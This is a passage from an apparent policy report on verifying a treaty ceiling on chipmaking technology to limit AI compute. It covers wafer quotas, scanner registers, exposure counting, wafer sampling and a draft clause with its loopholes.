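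A quota limits the number of chips directly and costs consumers little. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it to the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on expected legitimate use. Governments could raise or lower the quota as risks changed. But a quota becomes less effective as chips improve. A quota of 10,000 wafers a year, filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, would provide about 1.3 million PFLOP/s at 16 bits before yield losses, and the next generation would provide more. Under a 28 nm ceiling, the same number of wafers would provide 40,000 to 50,000 PFLOP/s, about as much as 50,000 H100s. Together, a wafer quota and a ceiling come close to limiting computing power, which neither does alone.

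In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe a moratorium on making AI chips. They cite forecasts from 2025 that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. A halt is easy to check because satellite images and electricity use show whether a fab is running. They rate the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready but say fab inspections still need significant work. They think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without controls on existing chips or on research.

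How much a ceiling adds to a halt depends on what the halt covers. If it covered only AI chips, fabs could still make 3 nm phone processors, which inspectors would have to keep checking, and a state that withdrew might have new AI chips within months. A 28 nm ceiling would extend that delay to between one and six years, depending on the state's experience. If the halt closed every advanced fab, a ceiling would be needed only to stop older fabs from taking over their work. Either the ceiling or the wider halt would leave consumers without new phones that use advanced processors.

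A ceiling works best as protection against a country withdrawing from the treaty. It also means inspectors don't have to decide what a chip is for. But better software would gradually offset the ceiling's effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for the 12- to 17-fold loss from a 28 nm ceiling in about two and a half years, so the treaty would have to restrict some AI research too.

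For parties that mainly fear cheating, tracking and a quota on wafers offer most of the benefit of a ceiling and are far less burdensome. A ceiling is worthwhile only if they also think a member might leave and doubt that they could respond within a few months.

### Machines, sensors and records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects well enough against chip tampering and argues for several layers of checks, which a ceiling would also need.

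Inspectors could check an EUV ban mainly with a register of machines. ASML has sold only a few hundred EUV scanners, so inspectors could visit each one and confirm that its owner had dismantled it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register that also covers optics, lasers, masks, process gases, measuring tools and packaging equipment, with tags on individual parts. Their list includes EUV scanners but not immersion scanners, which a register for a node ceiling would have to cover. Even a complete register would show where each scanner was but not what it printed. A register would also miss machines that a state secretly built for itself, like the Shenzhen prototype.

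Inspectors could count exposures to check what the scanners were doing. Baker suggests measuring production with instruments attached to chipmaking machines or their power supplies. Suppose a state declares 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, with a dozen immersion exposures each. Its scanners should record 1.2 million exposures a month. A 7 nm wafer takes 60 to 100 exposures, so a large secret 7 nm line would push the count well above what the declared wafers require.

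A state could hide a small production line within the margin of error. Fabs repeat faulty exposures and run test wafers, so the totals will never match exactly. If inspectors tolerated a 3% discrepancy, the state could hide 36,000 exposures a month, enough for 360 to 600 wafers at 7 nm. With the yields and chip speeds assumed in the breakout example above, that output would provide the equivalent of 19,000 to 90,000 H100s a year. Scher and colleagues want to monitor any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s.

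Sensors on other machines would narrow the margin, because multipatterning requires more etching per layer. Inspectors could question a fab that did far more etching than its declared wafers required.

Service records provide a check that the host government does not control. An ASML engineer calibrating a scanner could see that it had been used more heavily than the fab declared, or that someone had tuned it for unusually accurate alignment. This check would not cover Chinese-made scanners or fabs that did their own maintenance. According to *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, EUV machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Suppliers could use such switches if a state broke the treaty, but the state's engineers might have had years to find a way around them.

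The number of masks is a good first clue to how advanced a process is, because a 7 nm chip needs roughly twice as many as a 28 nm chip. But an inspector who measured the pattern on only one mask could miss an advanced process. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process begin as temporary lines 130 nm apart, which is coarser than the 90 nm wiring of an ordinary 28 nm chip. The spacers that later divide that distance by four appear only in the recipe, the list of steps and settings for each machine.

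Fabs could show inspectors false recipes. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that fabs record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger and that auditors compare it with output and shipping data, much as drug regulators audit factories. To check a ceiling, auditors should also compare the recipes with sensor readings and the fab's chemical purchases. Falsifying all of these records consistently is much harder than altering one file.

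### Measuring wafers and finished chips

Measuring the wafers avoids the problem of false records. Fabs already use top-down electron microscopes to measure the lines on a wafer without damaging it. Inspectors could bring their own microscope, choose wafers at random and measure the top layer. Pitch is easy to measure accurately because the lines repeat, so an error of 5 nm across a row of 50 lines changes the average pitch by only 0.1 nm.

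If a share f of the wafers breaks the rule and inspectors measure n of them, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors would have to measure about 640 wafers out of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching at least one of 360 illegal ones. Some illegal wafers would still pass because a coarse upper layer can cover the fine layers beneath it, so inspectors would have to cut up part of the sample or measure more wafers.

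The calculation also assumes that the illegal wafers are among those inspectors can sample. Baker notes that Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme, discovered in 1991, in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. SMIC's wafer bridge would make it easy to hide chip production in the same way. Baker proposes checking buildings against their declared plans to find hidden rooms, monitoring everything that enters and leaves, and watching suppliers' sales for signs of an undeclared fab.

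Wafers are also easy to move. Even four months' output from the secret line above would be at most 2,400 wafers, which would fit in fewer than 100 standard carriers. Scher and colleagues' draft gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But it allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country, and both the United States and China must approve them, so either could block an inspection of its own fabs. Inspectors would need an automatic right of access, because those two countries have the most to gain from breaking a ceiling.

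Inspectors would also need access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA carries out these inspections under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Anyone can buy a finished chip and cut it open without permission from the fab or its government. TechInsights identified SMIC's first 7 nm process this way, though only about a year after the chips began shipping. A state preparing to break a treaty would probably keep the chips in its own data centres rather than sell them. If the treaty also tracked AI chips, inspectors already visiting those data centres could take a few away for teardown. Inspectors can detect a breach of a pitch limit from a teardown, but they cannot use it to prove which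 kind of scanner made the chip.

Insiders may be the best source on a small hidden production line. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. A 7 nm line needs many specialists, and any of them could report it if the treaty offered them protection abroad.

### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers guard their manufacturing recipes and have promised to protect their customers' designs. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that seeking more assurance of compliance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. AI makes this tradeoff harder because better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer secrets from the same data.

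Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design, as Baker describes. The equivalent for a fab would be a microscope that reported the smallest pitch it found and stored no images. The fab's operator would worry that the microscope was secretly keeping images, and the inspectors would worry that the operator had tampered with it. To address both worries, the two sides could build a batch of microscopes together, use some for inspections, and let each side take others apart to check them.

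A 28 nm ceiling would make secrecy less of a problem because the recipes still in use would be old and widely understood. Customers' designs would still be valuable, but inspectors could measure the pitch in a small area without seeing enough of the circuit to copy it.

Memory fabs are the exception because they would go on using multipatterning, and a full recipe from one could help an inspector's own country prepare for a breakout. Inspectors at those sites should therefore receive only counts and measurements. Baker also warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly may be more disruptive and raise greater security concerns than inspecting chips, which is another reason to rely on measuring wafers where possible.

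### A sample clause and its gaps

A clause for a 28 nm ceiling could begin like this:

> 1. No Party shall make, or allow anyone in its territory to make, logic wafers on which any layer has lines less than 80 nm apart, measured centre to centre.
> 2. No Party shall keep EUV lithography machines, or more immersion scanners than Annex A permits.
> 3. Inspectors may measure any wafer, at any time, in a building that contains an immersion scanner.

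It gives these results for some real and imagined cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical 28 nm chip, wires about 90 nm apart | Legal |
| AI chip made at 28 nm, like Google's first TPU | Legal |
| Intel's 22 nm process, wires 80 nm apart and fins 60 nm apart | Breach, because of the fins |
| TSMC's 20 nm process, wires about 64 nm apart | Breach |
| SMIC's N+3 process | Breach in the fins, gates and finest wires |
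| 80 nm lines made with spacers | Legal |
| 58 nm lines made on a dry scanner | Breach, but inspectors may have no access |
| Upper wiring added to imported N+3 wafers | Unclear |
| Processor wafers made in a memory fab | Breach, but hard to spot |

The clause handles existing processes well. It also permits 28 nm AI chips, which a separate quota would have to limit.

The most serious gap is that fabs could legally use spacers. A fab could print temporary lines 160 nm apart and use spacers to halve the pitch to 80 nm. It would gain nothing commercially, since one immersion exposure can print the same lines, but its engineers could practise double patterning every day. If their country withdrew from the treaty, they would only need to start from a finer pattern.

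The word "make" leaves a loophole for imported wafers. On N+3, the wires in the fourth to sixth levels are 80 to 82 nm apart. A member could import half-finished wafers from a state outside the treaty, add those levels, and argue that it had made nothing finer than 80 nm. "Process" would be a better word because it would cover work on wafers that already have finer features.

Memory needs an explicit exemption, because current DRAM would breach the 80 nm limit. Applying the limit only to "logic wafers" is risky, because memory chips contain some logic and processors contain some memory, and a chipmaker could dispute which kind it was making. It would be safer to apply the limit to every wafer and list the exempt memory designs. Inspectors in a memory fab would then compare wafers with the list.

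With these changes, the first paragraph would read:

> No Party shall process, or allow anyone in its territory to process, a wafer on which any layer has lines less than 80 nm apart, or on which spacers or more than one exposure set the distance between parallel lines. Annex B lists the memory designs exempt from this rule.

The new wording still lets 28 nm fabs use a second mask to cut gate lines to length, because the cuts do not change the distance between the lines. It also permits one exposure for horizontal lines and another for vertical ones. The third paragraph should cover every building that has a 193 nm scanner, dry or immersion, and any building that exchanges wafers with such a building.

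The ban on spacers would be the hardest part to enforce. Lines made with spacers are often unevenly spaced, but a careful fab could make the unevenness too small to prove that spacers were used. Inspectors would have to find a wafer with the spacers still on it or rely on the deposition and etching sensors. They would need to watch most closely during the notice period before a withdrawal, when the departing state would have the strongest reason to start running test wafers.
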